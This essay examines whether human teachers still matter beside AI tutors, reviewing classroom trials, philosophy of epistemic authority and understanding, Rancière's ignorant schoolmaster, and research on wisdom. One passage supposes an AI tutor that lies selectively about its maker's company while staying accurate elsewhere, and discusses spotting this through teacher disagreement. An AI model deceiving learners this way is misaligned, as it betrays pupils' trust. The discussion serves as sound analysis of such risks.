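The trial can't show what LearnLM would have achieved alone, because tutors corrected it and the platform gave it an explanation of the misconception behind each wrong answer. LearnLM therefore never had to work out why a child was stuck. The trial also didn't test whether knowing that a person is there makes a difference to a child, because pupils couldn't see which kind of chat they were in.

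Three of the five tutors interviewed said that LearnLM's drafts had improved their own teaching, for instance by prompting them to ask how a pupil had reached an answer before diagnosing the mistake. If they carried this into the chats they ran alone, it narrowed the measured gap between human tutors and LearnLM. Oreopoulos and Low describe a trial by Wang and colleagues in which human tutors received suggestions from an AI as they taught. Their students' rate of mastering a topic rose by four percentage points, and the least experienced tutors benefited most. AI may thus make human teachers better sources of instruction, at least while pupils still come to them. Schools could also use the help to give each tutor more pupils. Stanford SCALE's *Two Emerging Strategies for Using AI in Tutoring* notes the resulting trade-off between cost and personal connection.

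### AI tutors in ordinary lessons

In the remaining trials, all students kept their human teacher and some also used an AI. *Teaching with Gemini* (Google's LearnLM team and Fab AI, 2026) reports a trial with 1,763 students in 48 maths classrooms in Sierra Leone. Half the classrooms used Google's Gemini in two of their four weekly lessons for eight weeks. The teacher chose the goals, wrote the opening prompts, had students work in pairs on a shared device, and then led a discussion. On an independent test, the Gemini classrooms scored 0.26 standard deviations higher than those with ordinary lessons (95% interval 0.03 to 0.49).

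Students with higher first test scores gained more, by about 0.2 for each standard deviation in that score. If the relationship is linear, a student one standard deviation above the average gained about 0.45, and one equally far below gained about 0.06. The weaker students, who presumably most needed another explanation, benefited very little from always having one available. *Teaching with Gemini* names motivation and reading as likely obstacles, and says that better AI explanations alone will not remove them. It also calls the teachers' role as essential as Gemini's, which is plausible, but the trial could not test this because no classroom had Gemini without a teacher.

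*Evaluating AI Tutoring at the Speed of Innovation* (2026) reports a trial of an AI platform called Medly with British pupils revising for GCSE science, the exams they take at about 16. Pupils who used Medly did 0.33 of a standard deviation better than those who revised as usual. But only 644 of the 929 pupils who took the first test took the last one, and more dropped out of the group without Medly. If the dropouts were weaker or less keen than the rest, the true effect could be different.

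*Instructor-designed AI improves learning in a randomized trial across 19 universities* (Li, Bray and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest trial, which followed 7,200 students over three semesters, mostly in applied maths, statistics and business. Instructors designed whatever AI tools they thought would suit their students, from practice tutors to simulated clients whom students had to interview. Classes with the tools scored 0.26 to 0.32 standard deviations higher on exams taken without AI, depending on whether one averages over classes or students. Attendance, participation and course ratings did not change measurably.

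When students were asked what to improve, 23.5% of those who commented wanted AI used more regularly in the course, and only 3% asked for continued human support. One instructor reported that fewer students wrote or came to office hours. This is limited evidence about what students choose, because they still had a human instructor and may not have thought they could lose that support.

Li and colleagues credit the gains to instructors' knowledge of their own classes, and contrast their trial with earlier studies in which a standard tool did harm. The trial doesn't test this explanation, since no class got a standard tool. They also note that many existing studies covered a single course or lasted only hours or weeks, so their results may differ from the trial's for other reasons.

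AI can most clearly do harm by doing the student's work. Oreopoulos and Low summarise an experiment by Bastani and colleagues, who gave high-school students GPT-4 for maths practice. Students with unrestricted access solved more practice problems but then did worse on an exam taken without it. A second version, which guided students as a tutor would, avoided this loss. A more capable model would not remove the danger and could easily make it worse, because it would do more kinds of homework and do them better.

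Restricting an AI tutor doesn't always improve learning. In *AI Tutoring Enhances Student Learning Without Crowding Out Reading Effort* (Fischer, Rau and Rilke, 2025), 334 university students prepared for an exam from a textbook. Those who also had an AI tutor scored 0.23 of a standard deviation higher, and students who could use it throughout did better than those who first had to read alone. Bastani and colleagues had limited what the AI would give away, while Fischer and colleagues limited when students could open it. Fischer's students also had a reward that depended on the exam, which gave them a reason to use the tutor to learn, whereas a fourteen-year-old with a worksheet may only have a reason to finish it.

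### Who gets the student to work

Students often ignore an AI tutor when using it is optional. Oreopoulos and Low studied this for two years at 18 middle schools in Tennessee, among pupils who were behind in maths. In randomly chosen grades, pupils practised on the learning platform Khan Academy in scheduled daily sessions of 25 to 40 minutes, in small groups with a teacher or specialist. Khan Academy's AI tutor, Khanmigo, was one click away. The other grades had their usual extra maths, often on other software. The Khanmigo grades gained 0.06 to 0.08 of a standard deviation more per year, about what one would expect from earlier research on Khan Academy without AI.

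Almost every pupil tried Khanmigo, but the typical pupil wrote to it on only a third of the days they practised, and in only 17% of the exercise sessions in which they made a mistake. Most messages were one- or two-word answers or clicks on suggested prompts, and 14.5% contained a mathematical question or a step of reasoning. In January 2026 Khan Academy made the tutor open automatically, but pupils wrote to it no more than before. In *What I found compelling in a new randomized trial of Khan Academy*, the platform's founder, Sal Khan, stresses a higher figure from the same trial, 0.14 for a full year of active participation. That figure still covers the whole programme, which was mostly ordinary practice. Khan has also called the AI tutor a "non-event" for most students, Chalkbeat reports. Use was even lower in a Stanford study that LA School Report describes. Students there were supposed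 to do two half-hour sessions a week with an AI tutoring program, but averaged about two minutes a week in one district and five in another.

Low use limits what a cleverer tutor could achieve. Suppose, very roughly, that a tutor's benefit equals the help it gives when a pupil asks, multiplied by how often the pupil asks. If pupils ask 17% of the time, a new tutor would have to be almost six times as helpful as Khanmigo to do as much good as Khanmigo would if they always asked. A superintelligence might be six times as helpful, but it is hard to see how it could be when teaching a basic skill such as long division.

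In the trials where AI tutors did well, something other than the AI usually got students to use it. The Harvard students had an appointment, with a proctor watching over Zoom. The *StudentBench* volunteers had signed up for a paid study, and Eedi opened a chat as soon as a pupil made a mistake. In Sierra Leone, teachers built lessons around Gemini, and 69% of students reached the 12 hours the researchers had asked for. The Tennessee pupils also had a teacher in the room, so an adult's presence is evidently not enough to get students to use an AI tutor. The difference may be that the Sierra Leonean teachers made talking to the AI part of the lesson, while in Tennessee it was up to the child.

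Adding people to software that pupils already use is a more direct test of what people contribute. In *Improving Hybrid Human-AI Tutoring by Differentiating Human Tutor Roles*, Gurung, Thomas and colleagues (2026) followed 635 pupils at an American middle school who practised maths on IXL. They call IXL an AI tutor, but it is adaptive practice software, not a chatbot. In autumn the pupils used it without human tutors. In spring, university students tutored them over Zoom twice a week. Tutors checked on pupils who had scored below the median on the previous year's state test, with about four pupils per tutor and seven or eight minutes for each pupil. Pupils above the median could call a tutor if they wanted one, and got one to three minutes.

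Among the 287 pupils near the median, where the comparison is most reliable, practice time rose by 25% and the number of skills mastered by 36%. Their progress on a standardised test rose from about 1.3 to about 1.9 times the national norm. The norm for those months is only three or four points, so the improvement was about two points. Pupils' scores have a standard deviation of 13 to 18 points, which makes the effect between 0.1 and 0.2 standard deviations, a respectable result for a few minutes of attention. In the whole school, the improvement on the test was less than half as large and not statistically significant.

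Because everyone got tutors in spring, no group continued with the software alone. The same winter test ended the autumn period and began the spring one, so unusually low scores that winter would make the software look worse and the tutors better. Fifth-graders' average rose 13 points that spring, compared with a norm of 4, while sixth-graders' rose only 3. Pupils whose tutors came to them improved more on the test than the others, which fits the idea that struggling pupils need someone to approach them, but they improved less in the number of skills mastered on IXL.

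Other experiments support a role for people, though not all do. Gurung and colleagues cite a year-long randomised trial in which tutors alternated daily between two pairs of pupils, with one pair practising on software while the other was tutored. The programme raised scores by 0.23 of a standard deviation, almost as much as the 0.26 from a similar programme with a human tutor every day, and cost 30% less. In *How In-School Supervised Ed-Tech Support Produces Massive Learning Gains*, Oreopoulos, Keyes-Krysakowski and Agarwal credit in-school support and supervision for the improvement in an Indian study where all 83 schools had Khan Academy. However, Oreopoulos and Low cite an American study of a reading platform in which human tutors got children to use the platform more, but their reading scores did not rise.

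*What's Old Is New* (2026) describes a ten-week university probability course in which some students handed in homework, but their homework grade depended entirely on their performance in weekly small-group tutorials. This gave them a reason to do the work themselves, because an AI could write the homework but could not answer for them in the tutorials. The paper reports that students learned more this way.

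People in these trials seldom needed to know more than the AI to help students. The university students on Zoom needed only middle-school maths, and they helped struggling pupils mainly by turning up, noticing who had stopped working, and saying something about it. That help remains useful even as AI gets better at mathematics. To replace these tutors, an AI would have to be better than they are at getting a bored twelve-year-old to try the next problem, and none of these trials compared people with AI on that.

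## Whether to believe a human teacher when a better source is available

A teacher who gets a bored twelve-year-old to try the next problem is useful even if an AI knows more. But teachers also tell pupils things, and pupils mostly believe them without checking. When a teacher and an AI tutor give different answers, and the AI is right much more often, the pupil seems to have no reason ever to side with the teacher. Philosophers have argued for years about how far to rely on a source that knows better than you do, mostly thinking of human experts such as doctors and scientists. Some have recently extended the argument to AI.

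### Letting an authority replace your own reasons

Linda Zagzebski's *Epistemic Authority* (2012) shaped much of this debate. An epistemic authority is someone or something more likely than you to be right about a question, so you have reason to believe what it says. Baril's review of the book explains how Zagzebski argues for such authority, starting from trust in oneself. People can't check whether their senses and memory are reliable without using them, so they have to trust them. Other people have much the same faculties, so it would be inconsistent not to give them some trust too. Some of those people are better placed to answer a given question. Anyone who conscientiously judges that they are more likely to reach the truth by believing such a person than by working alone should treat that person as an authority.

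Zagzebski adds a condition called preemption, under which the authority's belief is a reason that "replaces my other reasons" on the question rather than adding to them. Suppose a patient thinks a rash is an allergy because it appeared after a change of soap, and the doctor diagnoses scabies. The patient should believe it is scabies because the doctor does, and stop using the soap as a reason either way. If the doctor had diagnosed eczema, the patient would have had just as good a reason to believe that. Zagzebski counts thermometers and GPS systems as authorities in this sense, so the account does not rule out a machine.

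The main argument for preemption, from the legal philosopher Joseph Raz, is based on track records. If a doctor diagnoses 90% of rashes correctly and a patient 60%, a patient who overrules the doctor on ten rashes will get about six right instead of nine. Overruling the doctor makes the patient less accurate unless the patient can tell when the doctor is wrong.

Sometimes a learner has evidence that an authority lacks. In the handbook chapter *Epistemic Authority*, Jäger (2022) retells a story by the philosopher Bocheński, who once trained as a pilot. Bocheński carefully planned a flight at 9,500 feet. His instructor called the plan nonsense, told him to fly at 5,500 feet by a different route, and left without explaining why. Bocheński eventually obeyed, but the story leaves open whether the instructor had considered the reasons behind the original plan. If not, those reasons were evidence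 the instructor lacked, and preemption, in which the authority's view replaces the learner's own reasons, would discard that evidence.

Preemption also has an odd result when the learner and the authority agree. A pupil who works out an answer and then hears the same answer from the teacher seems to have two reasons to believe it, but under preemption the pupil should stop relying on their own reasoning. Jäger reports Katherine Dormandy's objection that the two reasons together usually support the answer better than the teacher's word alone. Preemptionists reply that the teacher has probably already considered the pupil's reasons, so using both counts the same evidence twice. Jäger doubts that anyone can make this reply precise, because "the reasoning is sound" and "the teacher, who knows the reasoning, accepts the answer" are different pieces of evidence.

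### Whether an AI can be an authority

Rico Hauswald argued in *Artificial Epistemic Authorities* (2025) that AI systems can be authorities, as humans can. As Bell (2026) explains in *The Turk Is Mechanical, and Yet He Plays*, people already defer to things that have no beliefs or don't testify as a person does, so Hauswald defines an authority as anything that indicates the truth of a claim strongly enough that one should believe it. Bell objects that a tree's rings would then be an authority on its age, which reduces authority to mere reliability. Someone who accepts Zagzebski's thermometer example may not see this as a problem.

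Others deny that AI can be an expert at all. Ferrario, Termine and Facchini argue in *Experts or Authorities?* (2024) that high accuracy does not give a system genuine expertise. They draw on virtue epistemology, which explains knowledge through the knower's abilities and intellectual character. According to IBME's *New Publication*, a notice from a bioethics institute in Zurich, they grant AI only weak authority, and only in certain contexts. Majszak and Sartori (2026), in *AI, Experts, and Epistemic Authority*, answer a similar argument by another philosopher. They point out that people compare AI with experts to show that it could be a source of authority and trust, not to prove that it is an expert. They think AI may be both an instrument and an expert.

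For a pupil deciding which answer to believe, Majszak and Sartori seem to be right. Someone who wants to know whether 91 is a prime number needs a source that is usually right about primes, and the source's character matters only if it affects the answer. For a pupil who wants to learn, reliability isn't enough. Jäger's definition of an authority fits teaching better. An authority must be substantially further ahead than the learner and, because of this, able and prepared to help the learner reach the learner's own goals. Tree rings don't meet this definition, and a source that is right 80% of the time isn't far enough ahead of someone who is right 78% of the time. Jäger adds that a learner can also fail to benefit if the gap is too large. A superintelligence that explained things well would be able to help, but its abilities alone would not show that it was prepared to.

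### When the teacher and the AI disagree

*Epistemic Deference to AI* (Lange, 2025) describes two ways to treat an AI authority. Under AI preemptionism, the AI's answer replaces the user's other reasons. Under a total evidence view, which Lange defends, the user weighs the answer together with those reasons, and it may well outweigh them. A pupil's other reasons can include what a teacher said, so the teacher's word still counts under the total evidence view but not under preemptionism.

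Take a yes-or-no question where "yes" and "no" are equally likely beforehand. The AI is right 99% of the time and the teacher 85%, and their mistakes are independent, meaning that knowing one of them is wrong tells you nothing about the other. They disagree, so exactly one of them is right. The AI is right and the teacher wrong with probability 0.99 × 0.15, and the reverse has probability 0.01 × 0.85. The odds on the AI's answer are therefore

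(0.99 × 0.15) / (0.01 × 0.85) = 99 / 5.67 ≈ 17.5 to 1,

or 94.6%. The 99 is the AI's odds of being right, and the 5.67 is the teacher's. If they agree, the two numbers multiply instead, to 561 to 1. The table gives the confidence that a pupil should have in the AI's answer under each policy, and repeats the sum for an AI that is right 99.99% of the time.

| AI's accuracy | Teacher | Confidence if the AI's answer replaces the teacher's | Confidence if the pupil weighs both |
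|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | agrees | 99% | 99.8% |
| 99% | disagrees | 99% | 94.6% |
| 99.99% | agrees | 99.99% | 99.998% |
| 99.99% | disagrees | 99.99% | 99.94% |

In this example both pupils always side with the AI, because a single teacher who is right 85% of the time can't outweigh it. The two policies therefore produce right answers equally often, and Raz's argument about track records doesn't favour either. But the pupil who weighs both sources also knows which answers are more likely to be wrong. In 10,000 questions, the less accurate AI makes 100 mistakes and the teacher disagrees with it 1,570 times, including on 85 of those mistakes. A pupil who looked up every disputed answer would find a mistake about once in 18 tries, which might be worth the trouble if a lot depended on the answers.

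With the 99.99% AI, a pupil would have to look up about 1,770 disputed answers to find one that the AI got wrong. The teacher is as accurate as before, but nearly all the disagreements are now the teacher's errors. Three teachers who independently agreed would outweigh the 99% AI, and six would outweigh the 99.99% AI. But real teachers share textbooks and training, so six of them are rarely six independent sources.

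Lange's objections to AI preemptionism mostly concern cases where the AI is wrong. Lange argues that a system with an excellent record comes to seem infallible, so users assume it has already taken their own reasons into account. It also gives few signs of failure, because its wrong answers can look exactly like its right ones, whereas a human expert may hesitate or contradict themselves. Lange also objects that an AI may give no reasons for its answer, so a doctor who adopts its diagnosis gives up a medical argument and gets nothing in its place. This is less of a problem with a chatbot, which will give reasons if asked, although those reasons may not be what produced the answer.

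Lange's own rule is to defer by default and to hold back in four cases:

1. The question lies outside the area in which people have tested the AI.
2. There is evidence that it is biased or keeps making the same kind of error.
3. A comparably reliable person or AI disagrees.
4. The user has independent reasons that the AI plausibly did not consider.

This is closer to preemption than "total evidence" suggests. A teacher who is right 85% of the time is not comparable to an AI that is right 99% of the time, so the teacher's disagreement doesn't trigger the third condition, and the pupil defers to the AI. Yet if the teacher's word counts as evidence, that disagreement should make the pupil less confident in the AI's answer. Lange's rule therefore seems reasonable for choosing an answer but poor for judging how confident to be in it.

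An ordinary teacher is most likely to be right under the last condition. Suppose a pupil measures the boiling point of some water at 102 °C and asks an AI whether the water contains salt. The AI says it probably does, but the teacher says it doesn't, because that thermometer always reads two degrees high. The teacher's average accuracy on chemistry questions hardly matters here, because nobody told the AI about the thermometer. Lange suggests giving the AI the missing fact and asking again, which would settle the matter. So the teacher has this advantage only while the AI is missing facts about the classroom, and an AI tutor with a camera and a memory would be missing fewer of them.

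### Shared mistakes and dishonest answers

The sums assumed that the teacher and the AI make mistakes independently, but both may have learned from the same books. In the extreme case, the teacher is wrong whenever the AI is, and is also wrong on other questions. Then if they disagree, the AI must be right. If they agree, the AI's answer is 98.8% likely to be right, slightly less than before the teacher spoke. A pupil who wrongly assumed independence would put that probability at 99.8%, underestimating the chance of a mistake more than sixfold. Teachers who prepare their lessons with the same AI come closer to this extreme, as would a second AI trained on the same data, so their agreement would be very little evidence that the answer is right.

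Dishonesty is a bigger problem for the argument that pupils should always believe the AI. Baril notes that believing someone because they tell you something requires trust in their sincerity as well as their accuracy. Zagzebski argues for presuming sincerity in much the same way as for presuming accuracy: I naturally tell the truth unless I have some special reason not to, and other people are basically like me, so they probably do too. This argument is much weaker for an AI, because it is far from clear that an AI is like the listener in the relevant way, and being cleverer doesn't make it more similar. Pupils would have to judge its sincerity from its track record and from how it came to be built as it was.

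A track record protects pupils fairly well against random lies. If the 99.99% AI deliberately gave the wrong answer to one question in a hundred, it would still be right about 99% of the time, and the earlier sums would apply. But nobody has much reason to lie at random. An AI that misled pupils only about the company that makes it could still be right more than 99% of the time overall, but pupils would do far better to believe the teacher about that company. Lange lists freedom from social and economic pressure among the attractions of AI authorities. This looks optimistic, because the companies that train them are under such pressure.

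Human teachers could help expose an AI that lies about some subjects, even though any one teacher's disagreement proves little. A teacher who is right 85% of the time will disagree with the AI on about 15% of yes-or-no questions in subjects where it is honest, and on about 85% in a subject where it always lies. Twenty questions would usually be enough to show the difference. This only works if the teachers learned the subject from somewhere other than the AI and someone counts the disagreements. It wouldn't work for new discoveries that no human had checked.

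### Knowing that something is so and understanding why

So far the pupil has only needed the right answer. But a pupil can know from a reliable source that two odd numbers always add up to an even number and have no idea why. Hills (2013), in *Moral Testimony*, explains precisely what such a pupil lacks. Hills writes about moral questions, such as whether it is wrong to eat meat, but the abilities Hills uses to define understanding why something is true apply just as well to arithmetic.

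Two odd numbers add up to an even number because each makes pairs with one left over, and the two left over make another pair. A pupil who understands this can follow the explanation when someone else gives it and put it in their own words. They can work out the rule from the fact about pairs, and give that fact when asked why the rule holds. They can also do both for a similar case, such as working out that three odd numbers add up to an odd one and explaining that the three left over make one pair and a single. Hills argues that this is more like knowing how to swim than like knowing a fact. You can tell someone a fact, but people usually have to develop these abilities through practice.

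Jäger had made a related objection to preemption in *Epistemic Authority, Preemptive Reasons, and Understanding* (2015), which contrasts a "Hobbesian" approach to authority with a "Socratic" one. A Socratic authority helps people see how their reasons fit together and, like Plato's Socrates, may not know the answer. Jäger notes that schoolteachers usually want pupils to see where their reasoning went wrong and where it was right, rather than drop their own reasons and adopt the teacher's view. A pupil who thinks that two odd numbers must add up to an odd one, "because odd things stay odd", needs to find out what is wrong with that thought. A pupil who just replaces it with the correct rule may well make the same mistake on the next problem.

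Pupils can still reasonably take someone's word for things. Hills thinks it can be rational to pass up knowledge in order to work something out and understand it. The blog post *testimony and moral understanding* (2013) replies that being told may be less than ideal, but people wouldn't necessarily understand more if they ignored reliable testimony. This seems right about odd numbers. A pupil who has heard the rule can still look for the reason, and won't waste time trying to explain something false. The practical danger is that the pupil won't look for the reason, as may have happened with some of Bastani's students who had unrestricted access to GPT-4.

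The more important reply is that teachers can say much more than "it's even". *Moral Understanding and Cooperative Testimony* distinguishes deferential testimony, where the speaker has done nearly all the thinking, from cooperative testimony, which draws significantly on what the listener already thinks. A pupil who hears "each odd number has one left over" and works out the rest has relied on the speaker only for a hint. On this view testimony can be a source of understanding, because taking someone's word is only one way to learn from what they say. Hills's view leaves some room for this, since following an explanation is one of the abilities on the list and a learner can practise the others afterwards.

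If a good explanation can convey understanding, it is hard to see why it must come from a human. Baggio asks in *Counter-closure principles in the age of complex software systems* whether AI systems that lack understanding can still produce it in their users. The British trial with LearnLM gives some evidence that they can. Pupils taught by LearnLM, with human tutors checking its messages, did at least as well on the next topic as pupils taught by human tutors alone. This is close to one of Hills's tests for understanding, which is applying an idea to a new case. Researchers could measure this without establishing whether LearnLM itself understood fractions.

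The argument from understanding therefore doesn't favour human teachers as such. A pupil who takes the teacher's word understands no more than one who takes the AI's. But understanding does make the gap in accuracy less important. If the pupil can follow the argument about pairs, it doesn't matter whether its source is right 85% or 99% of the time, because the pupil can see that the argument works. A teacher who disagrees with the AI and gives a reason also offers the pupil something to examine, even though the teacher will usually be wrong.

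This only helps with arguments short enough for the pupil to check. For longer ones, the pupil has to go back to trusting someone. A dishonest tutor could also give a false explanation that makes the pupil feel they understand, much as a tutor could mislead a child about the minimum size of a fish using only true examples.

### A teacher who could not explain

The French philosopher Jacques Rancière went further and argued that a teacher needn't know more than the student. *The Ignorant Schoolmaster* (1987) tells the story of Joseph Jacotot, a French lecturer who went into exile when the monarchy returned and in 1818 began teaching at Louvain, now in Belgium. Many students who wanted to attend his lessons spoke Flemish but no French, and Jacotot spoke no Flemish. Through an interpreter, he told them to learn the French text of Fénelon's novel *Télémaque* (1699) from a bilingual edition, with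 the help of the translation. They were to repeat what they had learned over and over, and read the rest of the book well enough to recount it. Then he asked them to write in French what they thought of it. He expected dreadful mistakes, or nothing at all, and was astonished at how well they wrote.

Jacotot had explained no grammar or spelling. Rancière concludes that explanation is much less necessary than teachers think, and often harmful, because a student who always waits for an explanation mainly learns that they can't understand without one. He distinguishes the teacher's will from the teacher's intelligence. Jacotot's will kept the students at work, but they used their own intelligence to understand the book. A teacher in this role asks what the student sees, what they think about it and how they know, and checks that they have really looked. Someone who doesn't know the subject can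 do this. Jacotot went on to teach painting and the piano, which he said he knew nothing about. Rancière also describes how parents who can't read could teach their children to read, starting with a prayer the child knows by heart.

The Louvain story proves less than Rancière wants it to. Jacotot didn't know Flemish, but he was fluent in French, the subject he was teaching, so he could choose a suitable book and tell good French from bad. The students could also learn from the work Fénelon and the translator had put into the book, by comparing almost any sentence with its translation. The story shows that a teacher who can't explain may still teach, but not that a teacher can be ignorant of the subject. The painting and piano lessons would be better evidence, but we know of them mainly from Jacotot and his admirers.

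The students were also unusual because they were at university, could read, and had asked to come. Flemish uses the same alphabet as French and has borrowed many French words. France had ruled the region until 1814, so students of about twenty had grown up under a French-speaking administration and probably knew more French than the story suggests. There was no comparison group, and Jacotot judged the results himself, so a teacher deciding whether to stop explaining long division would want better evidence. Rancière might not be troubled by this, because he treats the equality of all intelligences as an assumption to act on, to see what follows, rather than as a finding.

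The university students who tutored over Zoom are better evidence for a modest version of the claim. Keeping a student working is part of teaching, and a teacher can do it without knowing more than the other available sources.

An AI could easily do some of what Jacotot did. It could supply the bilingual book, in any language and at any level, and keep asking a student what they see without tiring. LearnLM was, if anything, too persistent with its questions. An AI also has to judge when a student needs another push and when they have done enough, which looks like a skill better models could learn.

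It may be harder for an AI than for a human teacher to get students to do the work it demands. Jacotot's students knew that he would read their essays, whereas the pupils in Tennessee could ignore Khanmigo, and mostly did. Jacotot also couldn't explain a French verb in Flemish, however much a student begged, so his students had to work it out from the book. But students know that an AI tutor could give them the answer, and if it doesn't, they can usually get it easily from another AI. A company can build a tutor that withholds answers, like the version that guided students in Bastani's experiment, but it can't easily stop students from getting them elsewhere.

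If Rancière is even partly right, a human who knows far less than a superintelligence could still be a good teacher, with the AI taking the place of the bilingual book. The teacher could ask a student to explain a passage, point to the line that supports the explanation, and try again. But this is a stronger defence of human teachers in general than of trained ones. Jacotot thought an illiterate parent could do the job, so a school that agreed with him might see no reason to pay a mathematician to teach.

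## Whether greater intelligence brings greater wisdom

An illiterate parent can't help with algebra but may be the first person a child asks about a quarrel with a friend. People take such questions to parents, grandparents and favourite teachers without expecting them to be unusually clever. A human teacher could be far behind an AI in every school subject and still be wiser if wisdom is largely separate from intelligence. But if wisdom is mostly intelligence applied to people's lives, the AI will probably overtake the teacher in wisdom too.

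### What psychologists mean by wisdom

In 2020 the psychologist Igor Grossmann and colleagues surveyed researchers who study wisdom and drew up a common definition. *Imagining and building wise machines* (Johnson, Karimi and colleagues, 2024), a paper Grossmann co-wrote on whether AI could be wise, summarises the definition in two parts. Wise people have moral aims: they balance their own interests against other people's, pursue the truth and care about the common good. They are also good at metacognition, or thinking about their own thinking. They consider the context, look at a problem from several points of view, weigh both short-term and long-term effects, and know the limits of their own knowledge.

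One of the paper's examples is Daphne, a world-class cardiologist who consults a junior colleague because he knows more about a patient's history. She would presumably beat him in any cardiology exam, but she is wise because she notices that her advantage doesn't extend to this patient. In the version published in a journal in 2026, Johnson and colleagues argue that people need wisdom for problems that calculation can't solve. Two values may conflict with no common scale to compare them on, nobody may be able to list the possible outcomes, or the choice may change what the person wants. Someone deciding whether to have a child faces all three problems at once. Intelligence tests leave out such questions because examiners need correct answers to score against.

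The moral part of the definition matters a good deal for AI. A skilled swindler sees things from the victim's point of view, plans ahead and knows what he doesn't know, but few people would call him wise. A superintelligence could likewise have all the intellectual parts of wisdom without the moral part, depending on what its developers trained it to aim for. People with wise metacognition also tend to be more cooperative, and Johnson and colleagues are hopeful that AI might follow the same pattern. But they suggest that people may serve the common good partly because they deal with the same partners repeatedly and have reputations to protect. A superintelligence that no longer needed anyone's cooperation might not have these reasons.

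Among people, the measured link between wisdom and intelligence depends on the test. As Glück and Weststrate explain in *The Wisdom Researchers and the Elephant* (2022), tests that concentrate on the cognitive side of wisdom correlate more strongly with intelligence, while tests of the other side correlate more strongly with people's values and well-being. No single figure therefore describes the relationship, but a hypothetical one shows what a correlation would imply. If both qualities follow bell curves and their correlation is *r*, then the less intelligent of two randomly chosen people is the wiser one with probability

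½ − arcsin(*r*)/π.

If the correlation between intelligence and wisdom is 0.3, the less intelligent of two randomly chosen people is the wiser one about 40% of the time. Even if the correlation is 0.6, this happens about 30% of the time. A pupil would therefore often be right to take a personal problem to the less intelligent of two teachers.

If the relationship stayed linear, a very large gap in intelligence would change the answer. With *r* at 0.3, a superintelligence 14.3 standard deviations above the average in intelligence would be expected to be 0.3 × 14.3 ≈ 4.3 above it in wisdom, a level that about one person in 100,000 reaches. But nobody has data from anywhere near that level of intelligence, and among the managers Antonakis and colleagues studied, leadership ratings rose with IQ only up to about 120. An AI also differs from a person with a very high score, so the correlation is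 some evidence about more and less intelligent human teachers but very little about a superintelligence.

### The case for lived experience

Suppose a teacher once fell out with her brother over an inheritance, and he died before they made up. When two of her pupils stop speaking to each other over a borrowed phone, she knows that someone who waits for the other person to apologise first may lose the chance to make up. An AI may have read thousands of such stories, but it has not lived through any of them.

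In the 2026 book chapter *What Would It Look Like to Align Humans with Ants?*, the computer scientist Vincent Conitzer describes a possible superintelligence that understands physics and neuroscience far better than people do but has no access to what being human is like. He compares it to the philosopher Frank Jackson's imaginary colour scientist, who knows a great deal about colour but has spent her whole life in black-and-white surroundings and doesn't know what it is like to see red. An AI could similarly know a great deal about grief without knowing what it is like to grieve.

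The argument rests on the teacher's mortality as well as on feelings. She has one life, so she couldn't go back and try the other choice, and the years when she and her brother weren't speaking were a large part of the time they had. She also has to live with what she did. Johnson and colleagues note that guilt and shame make it painful to break a promise, and that people who share a culture can count on one another to feel them. An AI may not share these emotions. *Architectural Wisdom* (2026) adds that an agent without lasting memory can't "preserve regret" or learn why its earlier reasoning failed. Engineers can give an AI a better memory, but an AI that records its mistakes may still not care about them.

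Some older psychological theories would settle the question by defining wisdom as something people gain by reflecting on their own lives. This seems too easy, because a child with a problem needs good advice wherever it comes from. The Humanist's *Our A.I. Alignment Imperative* (2025), a popular version of the argument, lists empathy "rooted in lived experience" among the capacities that only humans have. It was written with the help of ChatGPT, Perplexity and Gemini, so tools without lived experience can evidently help describe its value.

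The best reply is that anyone who gives advice has to go beyond what they have lived through. The teacher has had one family quarrel, but perhaps no divorce, bankruptcy or emigration. On those subjects she relies on other people's accounts, as an AI does, and she has heard far fewer of them. *Advice quality and source disclosure shape trust in AI-generated ethical advice* (Meincke, Nave and Terwiesch, 2026) points out that centuries of argument about ethical dilemmas have produced millions of books and articles that developers can use to train a model. These records have gaps, since people who write about their lives are unusual and leave a lot out, but the teacher's friends and relations aren't a fair sample of humanity either.

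Experience doesn't reliably make people wise, either. *How to measure wisdom* (2013) reports correlations between age and scores on four wisdom tests, ranging from −0.17 to 0.15. The top-scoring quarter wasn't older than everyone else on any of the tests, and on one they were younger. The researchers had expected the wisest people to be older, so the tests may be missing something that comes with age. Three of the four were self-report questionnaires, which are a questionable way to measure wisdom.

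Having to live with a problem may even make people reason about it less wisely. Psychologists call this Solomon's paradox, after the biblical king who gave other people excellent advice but brought down his own dynasty. In the first experiment on it, described in *Do bystanders always see more than the players?*, people randomly assigned to think about somebody else's conflict reasoned more wisely than those assigned to think about their own. The effect may vary by culture. In *Awe and Wise Reasoning*, it looked stronger among Americans than among Chinese participants, but the difference was not statistically significant.

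An AI is a bystander to every human quarrel, and these experiments suggest that this might help it. However, the bystanders in the experiments had all had quarrels of their own, so the results can't show how well someone who had never had one would reason. Lived experience probably helps people give advice, but it is much harder to believe that one person's experience would help more than the records of millions of lives.

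### What blind comparisons of advice show

Language models already do well on tests of understanding other people. Schlegel, Sommer and Mortillaro (2025), in *Large language models are proficient in solving and creating emotional intelligence tests*, gave six models five standard tests. The models averaged 81%, compared with 56% for people in the original studies. Unlike the questions on these tests, though, problems that call for wisdom usually have no right answer. Researchers have therefore asked people to judge AI and human advice without knowing which was which.

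In *ChatGPT's advice is perceived as better than that of professional advice columnists*, Howe, Fay and colleagues (2023) took 50 questions from ten advice columns and showed each of 404 people one question with the columnist's reply and ChatGPT's. Participants rated ChatGPT's replies as more balanced, complete, empathetic and helpful. In *Attributions toward artificial agents in a modified Moral Turing Test*, Aharoni, Fernandes and colleagues (2024) asked 299 American adults to rate explanations of why various acts were right or wrong. Participants rated GPT-4's explanations higher than those of university students.

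Danica Dillion and colleagues compared OpenAI's GPT-4o with a stronger human adviser, the philosopher Kwame Anthony Appiah, who writes the New York Times column The Ethicist. According to Scientific American, 900 people rated GPT-4o's advice as "more moral, trustworthy, thoughtful and correct" than his. The difference was slight, and Meincke and colleagues point out that GPT-4o's training data may have included some of his columns.

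Meincke and colleagues avoided this problem by using 20 columns published after the release of GPT-4, the model they tested. They also gave GPT-4 one of Appiah's replies to imitate, so that judges couldn't identify its replies by their style. The judges were 17 academics and clergy with expertise in ethics, as well as business students and members of the public. When judges had to choose between the two replies, they chose GPT-4's 57% of the time. The public chose it most often, at 59.6%, followed by the experts at 55.5% and the business students at 51.3%. The experts made so few choices that their result is compatible with a true rate anywhere from about a third to three-quarters.

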